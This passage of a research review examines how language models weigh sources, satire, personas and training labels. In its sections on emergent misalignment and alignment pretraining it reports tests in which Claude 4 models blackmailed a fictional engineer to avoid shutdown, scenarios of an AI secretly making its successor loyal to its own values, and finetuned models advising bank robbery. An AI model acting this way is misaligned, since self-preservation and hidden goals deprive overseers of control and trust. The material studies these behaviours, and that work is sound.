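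The analyst's message came in several versions. One gave only the figure, another described a sensible method, and others added statistics. One version reported an impossible 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03% from 2,400 accounts. A sample of that size would normally give an interval about four percentage points wide, and one this narrow would require more than ten million accounts. Another version used jargon from an unsuitable method.

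The researchers measured the analyst's influence with the *Source Preference Index*:

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c),

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the other sources. A score of 0 means that the model followed the others, and 1 means that it followed the analyst. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that the interval was suspiciously narrow but still gave the analyst's figure significant weight and estimated 52–55%. The other sources average 82.3, so taking the midpoint of the estimate gives

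SPI = (53.5 − 82.3) / (49 − 82.3) ≈ 0.86.

Across all three subjects tested (customer retention, marketing and public health), impossible statistics persuaded the models nearly as well as valid ones when the analyst disagreed with everyone else. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged an SPI of 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones, and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.48 and 0.58. Unsuitable jargon had little influence, so technical language alone was not enough to persuade them.

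Pradhan and Goley conclude that models can detect such errors but do not use this ability when combining sources. Models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time when they saw only the analyst's claim and were asked for a statistical review. But the customer retention results support the conclusion less strongly than the overall averages do. The table shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, averaged over different patterns of agreement, where 25% means equal weight.

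| Model | Figure only | Sensible method | Method and valid statistics | Method and impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 35 | 48 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 | 44 | 66 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 29 | 60 | 72 | 60 |
| Qwen 32B | 20 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 17 | 35 | 65 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25 | 45 | 62 | 46 |

Sonnet, Opus and GPT-5.4 gave the impossible statistics almost exactly the same weight as no statistics. According to the paper, a rational reader should give them no more weight than that, though such a reader might also trust the analyst's method less after seeing them.

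The marketing results do not test the conclusion well, because models rarely identified that error even when they saw the claim alone. The public health results support it best. In that case, the researchers changed a correlation from 0.71 to an implausible 0.97. Opus identified this flaw 96% of the time when it saw the claim alone, but in the chat the higher figure raised the analyst's share of influence from 75% to 84%.

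An instruction to check the statistics helped some models more than others. It lowered Opus's SPI by 0.24 for impossible statistics but only 0.05 for valid ones. Sonnet became about equally suspicious of both. Pradhan and Goley call the general result blanket scepticism, which fits Sonnet better than Opus.

### When the speaker and the style do not match

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) studied whether a model's trust in a speaker depends on the topic. Six models rated the credibility of meaningless New Age statements attributed to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. People in an earlier study had rated the physicist's statements higher, at 4.34 out of 7 against 3.69. But the models rated the spiritual leader's statements higher in ten of twelve tests, and the other two were practically ties.

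Guan then replaced the New Age vocabulary with terms such as *entropy* and *decoherence*, leaving the statements just as meaningless. The physicist now received higher ratings than the spiritual leader in ten of the twelve tests, mainly because the spiritual leader's ratings fell. The models seem to have judged whether the wording suited the speaker. But Guan used only two statements of each kind, so the result may depend on their exact wording.

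A related experiment asked models to answer as particular survey participants. When a trusted expert called the explanation for a religious belief "a mystery", the participants' confidence fell by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, but the models' hardly changed. For scientific beliefs, confidence fell by 1.1 points among the participants and by 1.0 to 1.6 points among the models. The models had apparently learned that "a mystery" is an acceptable answer in religion but not in science, and applied this distinction more strictly than people do.

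In Guan's last experiment, two villagers forecast river levels. One was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. All six models trusted the better forecaster more about the river, and five extended this trust to the forecaster's natural explanations of other events, such as that goat pens had caused a fever. They placed almost no extra trust in the forecaster's explanations involving spirits.

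Low initial belief could explain part of this difference, but not all of it. By the earlier formula, a source that is right 90% of the time should raise a belief from 50% to 90%, but from 2% to only 16%. Guan therefore raised the models' initial belief by telling them to answer as villagers in a world where people believe spirits exist. The difference remained in four of the five models.

Attributing a claim to a respected source can also make it less convincing to a model if the claim doesn't suit that source. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) reports that attributing clearly false claims to the World Health Organization moved four models slightly towards accepting them. When claims were worded in absolutist terms, the same attribution moved the models further away from accepting them.

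### Satire and hoaxes repeated as fact

When a search assistant repeats a joke or hoax, the search may have returned a poor page or overlooked a better one, the model may have missed clues in the page, or the model may have already learned the claim in training.

Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed over 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint project of the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. When asked why people hate Tesla, Perplexity used a satirical column to support the claim that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can provoke hostility. The column was relevant, so the error seems to lie in how the model interpreted it. The search system would also have contributed if it had removed a label identifying the column as satire.

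Press Gazette's *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* describes a case where the cause is less clear. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini cited a satirical segment on Radio France but linked to a *Telegraph* video. The attribution was wrong whichever source the answer drew on, and the mismatch makes it hard to tell whether Gemini misread the satire.

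Other registers caused similar problems. According to the BBC and EBU, Copilot presented a politician's praise of NATO in an interview as fact, which is a reading error. In another answer, it retrieved only promotional text from FIFA, football's governing body, and copied its tone, calling the 2026 World Cup a "historic event for global football". The journalists found that 6% of the answers to the main set of questions had serious problems distinguishing opinion from fact.

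One of the broadcasters, Finland's Yle, complained that assistants "treat all sources as equally reliable". This seems to conflict with the clear preferences that Schuster and colleagues found, but their models always had two contradictory sources to compare. A search assistant often has only one source for a claim, and a preference for better sources does not help if no better source covers the subject.

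In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the technology journalist Thomas Germain describes fooling ChatGPT with an article on his personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, which cited an invented contest in South Dakota. Futurism attributes the error to live web search, since the training data contained no such information. The main fault was therefore in retrieval, but a careful reader might also have doubted an unsupported claim that flattered the website's owner.

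Several chatbots have repeated false information about "bixonimania", an eye disease that researchers in Gothenburg invented and described in fake papers online. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot among them. They could have absorbed the claim in training or found it through search, and asking the same questions with search turned off would help to distinguish the two. The papers' academic style may have made the hoax more convincing, as *Is Deep Research Reliable?* would predict. The hoax also misled people. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers cited the papers in a journal article that was later retracted.

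Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several chatbots repeated false claims both before and after it published articles correcting them. The later errors could mean that the search missed the correction, or that the search found it but the model gave more weight to the false claim.

Assistants can also mistake fact for fiction. Two astronauts spent over nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. When Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that this had happened and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. It gave the Portuguese broadcaster RTP a very similar answer and cited no sources, so it had probably relied on its training when it should have searched for recent news.

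## How stories and other registers shape the assistant's own honesty

Training text shows how different speakers talk as well as what they claim, and a chat model has to adopt some way of speaking when it answers users. If a model learned how an assistant talks partly from satirists, fictional villains and worried articles about AI, those texts could make it less honest even without teaching it any false facts.

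### The assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare talking to an AI assistant with talking to a character in a story that the model is writing. This applies the persona hypothesis to the model's own voice. The argument that stories affect an assistant's honesty then runs as follows:

1. In pretraining, a model learns to write as many different characters.
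2. Post-training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it.
3. Post-training covers a limited range of situations. Elsewhere, the model falls back on how similar characters behave in its pretraining text.
4. Many of the characters most like an AI assistant come from science fiction and from articles about the dangers of AI, and a good number of them deceive people.

An assistant may therefore deceive people in situations that its post-training did not cover, even if it never mistakes fiction for fact. Someone who knows that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, never existed can still write a new scene in HAL's voice. So the signs of fiction that help a model distinguish Hogwarts from real schools do not prevent this kind of deception.

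Fictional machines may not be the main source of the assistant's character, though. Anthropic found that assistant-like behaviour corresponds to one direction in a model's activations, and that this direction is closely associated with helpful, professional human archetypes. HAL would then matter mainly when a model drifts from the Assistant towards another character, which the same research found can happen.

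Post-training may also override what the model learned from stories, a doubt Anthropic raises about its own researchers' theory. Pretraining teaches a model to simulate characters, so models with longer and more intensive post-training may behave less like characters. The scale of post-training grew substantially during 2025. Post-training might even give a model goals that do not belong to any character.

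### What novels add to an encyclopedia

Roland and So trained two copies of BERT, one with novels and one without, and the copy trained with novels predicted pronouns better. Understanding a pronoun requires keeping track of the people in a text, so they take this result as a sign that fiction improved the model's ability to do so.

They also read fifty of the sentences the models generated. When the training data was only Wikipedia, about half of the sentences sounded like a gentleman scientist writing about government or nature, and the rest resembled entries in a database of popular culture. When the training data included novels, about half of the sentences contained dialogue and another quarter described what characters thought or did. In one of these sentences, somebody hears that "our man died" and interrupts to check.

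Roland and So then looked for the passages in unseen novels where training on fiction had improved prediction most. Every passage had several characters, who often worked out each other's intentions from a face or a gesture. An assistant needs similar skills to address a user as "you" and guess what the user wants.

The experiment shows only what novels have that Wikipedia lacks. BERT might have learned the same things from forum threads and interviews, which are also full of people addressing each other. BERT also has no assistant character. Roland and So did not measure honesty, and keeping track of what other people know is as useful for deceiving them as for informing them.

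### Bad advice and the satirist's voice

Research on *emergent misalignment* gives more direct evidence that a model can pick up a character along with a register. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after finetuning on one narrow kind of bad example. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 questions with wrong answers in a single field, such as health or car maintenance. When a user asked the car-maintenance model for quick ways to make money, it first suggested robbing a bank.

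To find out what had changed, the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, each active on a particular kind of text. They trained it on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data and looked for features that became more active after finetuning on bad advice. Then they steered the original GPT-4o with the most likely candidates and picked the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

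The top feature, which the researchers named "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Six of the other nine relate to sarcasm, some more loosely than others. They include features for satirical bad advice, sarcastic remarks by fictional characters, scathing reviews and understatement. The last three respond to fan fiction, miscellaneous narration and first-person narrative. These labels are interpretations that the researchers and another model made by reading the text that most activated each feature.

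Obviously bad advice, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, tended to activate the features for satire and for sarcasm in fiction, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate the feature for understatement. Models trained on obviously bad advice also gave more satirical or absurd answers.

One would expect this from the way people write. Suppose that one adviser in fifty is a satirist, that satirists recommend avoiding doctors half the time, and that sincere advisers do so once in a thousand times. The chance that somebody who gives this advice is a satirist is then

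(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91.

The numbers are invented, and finetuning changes a model's weights rather than calculating a probability, but the incentive is similar. Wang and colleagues suggest that finetuning amplifies characters the model already has because they make the bad answers easier to predict.

Steering GPT-4o with the satire feature could make it state falsehoods, while steering it with the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors. A satirist's false statement is not a lie if readers get the joke, but a user who asks an ordinary question has no reason to expect a joke. The model's false answer is therefore a false default assertion, whatever register it comes from.

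Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong advice, so satire does not explain everything. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Researchers finetuned a model that had become misaligned from insecure code on 120 examples of secure code, and almost all of the measured misalignment disappeared. Later training can evidently override a character that brief finetuning brought out, though one more firmly established in pretraining may be harder to remove.

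Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Finetuning on bad advice amplified features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and role-play. The researchers then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features that can cause misalignment. They found villains on fan sites, accounts of domination and many opinionated blog posts. The documents that most strongly activated the sarcasm features covered many topics but shared a mocking tone, so these features seem to track register rather than subject matter.

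Training on such documents was not enough to make a model misbehave. Vetter and colleagues finetuned models to produce each human-written document in reply to a matching user prompt. They also had GPT-4o mini write questions and answers based on the same documents. In the most affected model, Gemma 3 27B, training on the human-written text led to misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and about a third of the answers were incoherent. Training on the machine-written pairs led to 10.4% misaligned answers, with under 10% incoherent. Pairs based on randomly chosen documents led to 4.0% misaligned answers, so the content contributed as well as the form.

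Vetter and colleagues suggest that finetuning ties a character from pretraining to the assistant's role. If so, training on assistant replies written in a villain's manner would change the assistant, while training on the villain's monologues would leave it mostly unchanged. The researchers cannot rule out that something else about machine-written text caused the difference. The models had also already been post-trained, so the experiment does not show what the same documents would do during pretraining.

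### Adding and removing text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect of pretraining directly by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with stories about evil machines. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus machine-written documents, making up about 1% of the data, in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and choose badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

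The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each with an acceptable action and a *misaligned* one that would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or otherwise pursue its own ends. In one, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own values while it appears to follow the official ones. The researchers based the extra documents on the first group of questions in the table, and not on the second group, which came from textbooks. The figures show how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

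| Training text | Questions with matching documents (%) | Held-back questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Negative documents added | 51 | 40 |
| Positive documents added | 9 | 6 |

The held-back questions are better evidence, because the first group had nearly 3,000 documents per question showing an AI making the same choice. Positive documents reduced misaligned choices on the held-back questions from 40% to 6%, and removing text about AI reduced them to 22%. Adding negative documents made no difference. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the 45% and 51% in the first column may reflect weak preferences more than bad intentions.

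All four models then received the same post-training, which used about two million example conversations followed by preference training. With a system prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on positive documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on negative documents also ended up better than the ordinary one, although some versions given negative text only late in training stayed worse. In Li and colleagues' experiment with 4chan text, a model trained on more abuse was easier to correct, which may help explain the improvement.

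Deception is one of the topics in the test, but Tice and colleagues' main results do not give a separate rate for it. A model could also learn to pick the honest option because people expect it, without becoming less likely to mislead a user. The experiment does not test fiction separately, because the added documents included science fiction and film plots as well as news articles, research papers and textbook chapters, and the filter removed both stories and sober commentary.

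OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test with a more specific measure of deception. The researchers took a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and trained one copy on Tice and colleagues' positive documents, another on the negative ones and a third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar tasks, rewarding correct answers. They left out safety training so that it would not hide the documents' effects.

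For the deception test, they used real ChatGPT conversations that reliably lead models to deceive, with identifying details removed. Each copy wrote the next reply, and another model checked its reasoning for deception. The copies trained on positive and negative documents did about equally well, and neither did worse than the copy with no extra documents. When the three copies worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. The copies ranked in the expected order only on Tice and colleagues' own questions, and even there the gaps were smaller.

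This is strong evidence against a simple version of the argument, that stories of deceitful machines make an assistant deceitful. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have helped a little by making alignment more prominent. Its researchers also wonder whether 340 million tokens were too few. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Tice and colleagues got large effects on their questions from about 500 million tokens late in training. The reasoning training and the more realistic tests are more likely explanations.

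### Stories about an AI that behaves well

In tests from 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this to gaps in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, whereas the tests gave the model emails to read and tools to use. They think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

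The researchers therefore tried to change how the model predicted an AI in a story would behave. They used a pretrained model to write plainly fictional stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, then finetuned it on ordinary conversations. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without the stories. Training on a larger collection, which combined stories with documents about the constitution, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

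Fiction may be useful here because a narrator can describe what a character is thinking. Other results in the same work suggest that training on an assistant's reasons matters more than training on its actions. When the researchers trained Sonnet 4 on conversations in which an assistant turned down similar temptations, its rate of misbehaviour fell from 22% to only 15%. When the assistant in the training conversations also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

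The closest test of fiction alone compares the constitution documents with the same documents plus about 12,000 stories. Adding the stories reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, but it also added 30 million tokens of training text. Many of the stories also portrayed an AI with good "mental health", such as one that sets boundaries and stays calm in difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether those themes matter or whether any stories about a kind AI would work.

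The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but this was an easier test of persistence than OpenAI's because the reinforcement learning itself rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI's results agree with Anthropic's on blackmail, one of the few tests on which OpenAI's positive documents did better than its negative ones. A blackmail scenario reads like a thriller, with a secret affair and a deadline, while the deception test used real conversations, so stories may influence a model most when its situation resembles a story.

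None of these figures measures honesty separately. The closest result is about self-reports. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can apparently learn a lot about a character without fully speaking as that character.

Lindsey (December 2026), who leads related work at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues turned to stories and principles partly because training on examples close to the test had failed to carry over to other situations, so their work is compatible with Lindsey's view. But that view is a reason not to treat a lower blackmail rate as a sign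 that the assistant is more honest in general.

### Whether invented documents could backfire

The essay *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, which its author calls speculative, argues that a capable model might react badly to this kind of training. The argument has four steps:

1. Developers fill the training data with invented documents that no other text refers to.
2. Models are good at inferring where a text came from, so a capable one could recognise these documents as fabricated.
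3. A model that understands its own situation would look for a character that fits this discovery.
4. Fiction supplies one in the child whose parents kept the truth from it, and who grows up to distrust them and rebel.

The resulting assistant would be more inclined to deceive its makers. The author cites Krasheninnikov and colleagues' finding that models can learn to treat reliable and unreliable sources differently, and prefers training data that is honest about the world. The constitution is acceptable on this view because it sets out principles without trying to change what Claude believes about the world.

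One commenter replied that no experiment supports the prediction. The commenter argued that a model that starts with good dispositions has less reason to resent its training than a neutral one that developers reshape afterwards. The commenter also cited *Believe It or Not*, which found that a source's apparent credibility made little difference to what models absorbed. The author answered that the same research found that implanted claims were brittle when they contradicted basic knowledge, and that it used about 20 million tokens, compared with 11 billion in Tice and colleagues' collection. The author added that if good characters survive post-training, suspicious ones might too.

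Another commenter doubted that a model would single out these documents. To do so, it would have to understand its situation during pretraining or recall the documents in detail later, and by then it would have read synthetic text written for many other purposes. The author replied that synthetic math exercises teach a skill, whereas alignment documents appear to describe the world.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from recognising a fabricated document to resenting its author. The same discovery is consistent with many other characters, such as a pupil who realises that a teacher made up the examples. The underlying concern is still reasonable, but its seriousness depends on register. A news article about an AI that never existed is a false report in a sincere register, while a story that is plainly fiction deceives nobody. Kutasov and colleagues got good results with such stories.

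Both commenters favoured telling the model what the documents are for, and one doubted that this would make them less effective. In *Believe It or Not*, however, an instruction to pretend stopped models from absorbing false claims, so a similar notice might weaken a character's influence. Early proposals suggested giving more weight to real documents that are likely to make a model cooperative. This could avoid the problem, but there may not be enough such documents.

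## Steering honesty with register and source labels

Suppose a developer labelled every training text with its register or source, and later put the label of a reliable register in front of each user's question. The encyclopedia entry on Lake Orra would carry the label "reference work", and the hotel's page would carry "advertising". When a tourist asked about ice, the question would reach the model under the label "reference work". The argument that this would make the model more honest runs as follows:

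1. During training, a model can learn what kind of text follows each label.
2. The labels separate texts that differ in reliability.
3. A prompt can include a label, and the model then writes as texts with that label do.
4. A model that writes like a reliable text gives more honest answers.

In the invented mixture used earlier, reference works give the true answer about Lake Orra 90% of the time, and the mixture as a whole gives it 63% of the time. An accurate label for reference works would therefore raise the chance of a true answer from 63% to 90%. Experiments show that models learn labels and often follow them, but hardly anyone has tested whether this makes their answers more honest.

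### Training with web addresses

Researchers call this *metadata conditioning*, metadata being information about a document such as its source or date. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used web domains as labels, because web collections already record them. Their method, MeCo, has two stages. For the first 90% of training, each text follows a line giving its domain, and training minimises

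L = −Σ log p(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where c is the label and the sum covers only the tokens of the text. The model reads the label but gets no credit for predicting it. For the last 10%, which the researchers call the cooldown, the texts have no labels, so the model also learns to work without them.

A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average, so MeCo used 33% less data. A model trained without the cooldown, which saw labels until the end of training, averaged 50.3% when the prompt had no label, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text.

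Gao and colleagues also replaced each domain with a random string, and the average stayed at 56.7%. The labels therefore seem to help mainly by grouping documents that belong together. The researchers suggest that this might teach the model to prioritise useful sources, or might just help it organise the text better, without any judgment about quality. Only the first explanation would lead a model to rely on one label more than another.

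Gao and colleagues trace the idea to CTRL, a 2019 language model whose training texts began with *control codes* such as the source domain. Users could put these codes in a prompt to get text of that kind. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, instead labelled text by quality, a method called *conditional training*. A separate model scores text by how well it fits human preferences. According to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), each sentence or line that scores above a threshold gets a "good" marker and the rest get a "bad" one. The model learns from both kinds, and users can then prompt it for the good kind. Of the five training objectives that Korbak and colleagues compared, conditional training gave the best results, with no loss of general ability.

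Falsehoods in web text were one reason for using a scoring model to label pretraining data. But the model would have to recognise a falsehood to mark it "bad", and a developer who had such a model would have less need for labels. Register labels are attractive because a classifier can assign them without knowing whether the text is true.

### Labels that speed up training and labels that steer

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared three kinds of label in 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text: full web addresses, a score for educational quality, and a pair of WebOrganizer categories, one for topic (such as "Health") and one for format (such as "Knowledge Article"). Format is the closest of these to register.

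Web addresses sped up training, but quality scores and topic and format labels made no noticeable difference. When prompts included five worked examples, the model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the ordinary model's final score. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce MeCo's benefit, possibly because they used different data and a different evaluation program. Their own version, which mixed in unlabelled texts throughout training, did show a gain from addresses.

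*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) revises the same group's earlier finding that only URLs help. Labels with finer distinctions, such as a two-digit quality score or a free description of topic and format, also sped up training, but broad categories still did not. This is discouraging for register labels, since the categories in CORE and WebOrganizer are broad. Probes also showed that models trained with URLs encoded more about a text's quality and its author's writing style.

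A label can still steer a model without having made its training faster. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi exaggerated the labels' influence with a technique called guidance:

P(word) ∝ P(word | no label) × [P(word | label) / P(word | no label)]^γ

With γ = 0 the label has no effect, and γ = 1 is the same as putting the label in the prompt. Higher values amplify the label's effect. The researchers mostly used γ = 1.5, and used GPT-4o to rate how well each model continued 50 openings about health and 50 about history. The table shows average ratings out of 10, first without a label and then with guidance.

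| Label | Health, trained with labels | Health, ordinary model | History, trained with labels | History, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | 8.19 → 8.70 | 7.98 → 8.12 | 5.70 → 6.73 | 4.88 → 6.45 |
| Topic and format | 8.01 → 9.07 | 7.75 → 7.66 | 5.35 → 7.15 | 5.19 → 6.04 |
| Quality score | 8.20 → 8.69 | 8.37 → 8.09 | 5.36 → 6.45 | 5.52 → 7.04 |

Topic and format labels steered best, although they had not sped up training. Small differences in this table mean little, because the ordinary model's health rating without a label varied from 7.75 to 8.37 across the three rows even though the task was the same. The ratings also combine correctness with coherence, plausibility and relevance, so a continuation could get a higher rating without being truer.

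Steering can make a model write nonsense just as effectively. With the labels "Fashion & Beauty" and "Personal Blog" and γ = 2, a model wrote that Julius Caesar's assassins killed him because of "his taste in makeup". At γ = 4, it gave too much jewellery as the reason.

### Invoking a label in a prompt

Gao and colleagues put web addresses in front of test questions to see whether a learned label could improve the answers. With no worked examples in the prompt, a trivia site's address raised their MeCo model's score on CommonsenseQA from 54.7% to 60.9%, while 4chan's address lowered it to 53.6%. In a separate test, Wikipedia's address made the MeCo model's text much less toxic. It also made an ordinary model's text less toxic, but by a smaller amount.

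Neither result concerns honesty. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and a polite text can be false.

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) ran a closer test in *MAPLE*, using questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures. They trained models on news articles with or without labels for the web address, country and continent. They then changed the country in the prompt and counted how often the model's preference moved towards the right answer for both countries.

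The 3-billion-parameter model trained with labels did this for 24.1% of the questions, compared with 21.4% for the model trained without them. For the 1-billion-parameter models, the figures were 7.8% and 6.0%. A model can evidently use a country's name in a prompt without special training, and training with labels added less than three points. Both answers to each question were true somewhere. Choosing a reference work's true answer over a forum's false one may use the same ability, but Mukherjee and colleagues did not test that.

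Training with labels can also make a model worse at recognising what kind of text it has been given when the label is missing. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small models on strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars. Half of the training strings had a label identifying their grammar. The models then had to complete new, unlabelled strings. Given five symbols, a model trained without labels completed 81% of the strings grammatically, but a model trained with full labels completed none. Given 25 symbols, the two models did about equally well (82% and 83%).

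Probes showed that the labelled model had almost no information about the grammar after five symbols. A model trained with labels does not have to infer the source from the text, so it may not learn to do so from a few words. The effect is milder with real web text. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, training with addresses improved the model's results by about a point when prompts contained five worked examples, and by almost nothing when they contained none.

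Many questions to a chat model are only a sentence long, which leaves little text to indicate a register. A developer could add a source label to every prompt, but would then have to choose the right one. An encyclopedia label suits a question about ice on a lake, but not a request for a poem on the same subject.

### What the TruthfulQA scores show

TruthfulQA was the only one of Gao and colleagues' ten benchmarks designed to measure truthfulness. MeCo raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5% at 1.6 billion parameters but did not raise it at any other size.

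| Parameters | Ordinary training (%) | MeCo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 3 billion | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| 8 billion | 35.2 | 35.0 |

The 1.6-billion-parameter model also improved by 7.5 and 2.2 points when the researchers trained it on two other web collections, so the gain at that size may be real. But each score comes from a single training run and a test of about 800 questions. The choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.7 points, enough to make most of the gaps in the table uninformative.

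A higher TruthfulQA score can also be a sign that a model has learned less. The model that never had a cooldown scored 41.0% on TruthfulQA, higher than any in the table, but only 37.2% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 64.8% for the ordinary model. The ordinary model's TruthfulQA score fell from 39.1% to 35.2% between its first 16 billion tokens and its last. In 2021, Lin and colleagues also found that models that had learned less repeated fewer misconceptions.

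Gao and colleagues also tested a label on this benchmark by including an invented web address in the prompt that suggested a fact-checking site. The MeCo model's score rose by 1.6 points, to 40.1%, and the ordinary model's rose by 1.9 points, to 37.1%. Training with labels therefore did not make the address more effective. The words in the address may have worked as an ordinary instruction, like the phrase "according to Wikipedia", which improved performance in earlier research when added to a prompt.

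Because of the surface pattern that Namjoo and colleagues found, a fact-checking label could raise the score just by making "no" more likely. The gain may therefore not reflect better knowledge of the facts.

### Accuracy without honesty

A label can make a model more accurate without making it more honest. Labeling text as reference material might even make the model less honest when it doesn't know the answer.

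Suppose the training text never gave the depth of Lake Orra. Encyclopedists who don't know a lake's depth usually leave it out, so a model learns from encyclopedias that a sentence about depth contains a number. Under the reference label, it would probably make up a number. Under a forum label, it might write "not sure, maybe 40 metres?", which sounds less authoritative but is more honest. Roland and So's Wikipedia-only model made a similar mistake when it invented elections of 1902.

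One of the continuations in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* has the same fault. The researchers used the address of a medical news site to steer a model's continuation of "Paris is known for". The model credited the city with the discovery of insulin and the X-ray, which scientists made in Toronto and Würzburg. The label had changed the subject and the tone, but it couldn't supply the missing knowledge. (A model this small makes such mistakes under any label.)

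Guidance makes overconfidence worse. In the Lake Orra mixture, an accurate reference label gives the true answer a probability of 90%, which matches how often reference works are right. Guidance with γ = 1.5 raises that probability to 95%, even though the training text is no more reliable. If the reference works had mostly repeated a misconception, guidance would have made the model more confident in it.

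If a developer chooses a register that hedges more, such as medical reports, the model may hedge where doctors do, which is not necessarily where its own uncertainty is high. It could qualify a well-known fact with *may* or *appears* and still confidently present an invented reference.

The effect of a label is also unclear when a model has a motive to mislead, as in the MASK benchmark. Those tasks call for registers such as public relations, so a reference label would conflict with the rest of the prompt. No experiment with labels has covered this case.

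Labels in pretraining might separately change what a model absorbs, but the results so far are mixed. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model absorbed less from definitions with an unreliable tag, but the warnings in *Believe It or Not* weakened only egregious claims, and imposing a fictional frame reliably required a module that edits gradients. Labeling a whole pretraining collection would have one advantage over those warnings, because the model would see many subjects under several labels and so have some evidence about where each claim holds.

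### Labels in a large model, and after chat training

Most of these experiments used models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese AI company StepFun, describes a far larger model, with 196 billion parameters, of which 11 billion are active for any token. StepFun put a readable label before each pretraining text, giving its content type (such as code, book, paper or web), language, domain and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model also learned to predict the labels. StepFun then dropped the labels from the loss, assuming the model had learned to use them by then.

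This shows that a developer can use content-type labels at commercial scale, but not that they improve the model. StepFun's account of the labels includes no comparison with a model trained without them and no test of honesty. The content types are also too broad to separate sincere assertion from fiction, since "book" covers both novels and textbooks. In later training, StepFun gave no reward to answers with fabricated citations or overconfident claims, so even if the finished model were unusually honest, the labels might not be the reason.

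Whether labels keep their effect after chat training is an open question. Gao and colleagues did not study it, and *Beyond URLs* leaves it to future work. Wikipedia's address still reduced toxicity after the cooldown, so 16 billion tokens of unlabelled text had not erased what the model had learned about labels. This suggests the effect could also survive chat training, but the cooldown used ordinary web text in every register, whereas chat training rewards a single way of answering. A model could learn to answer that way whatever label comes first.

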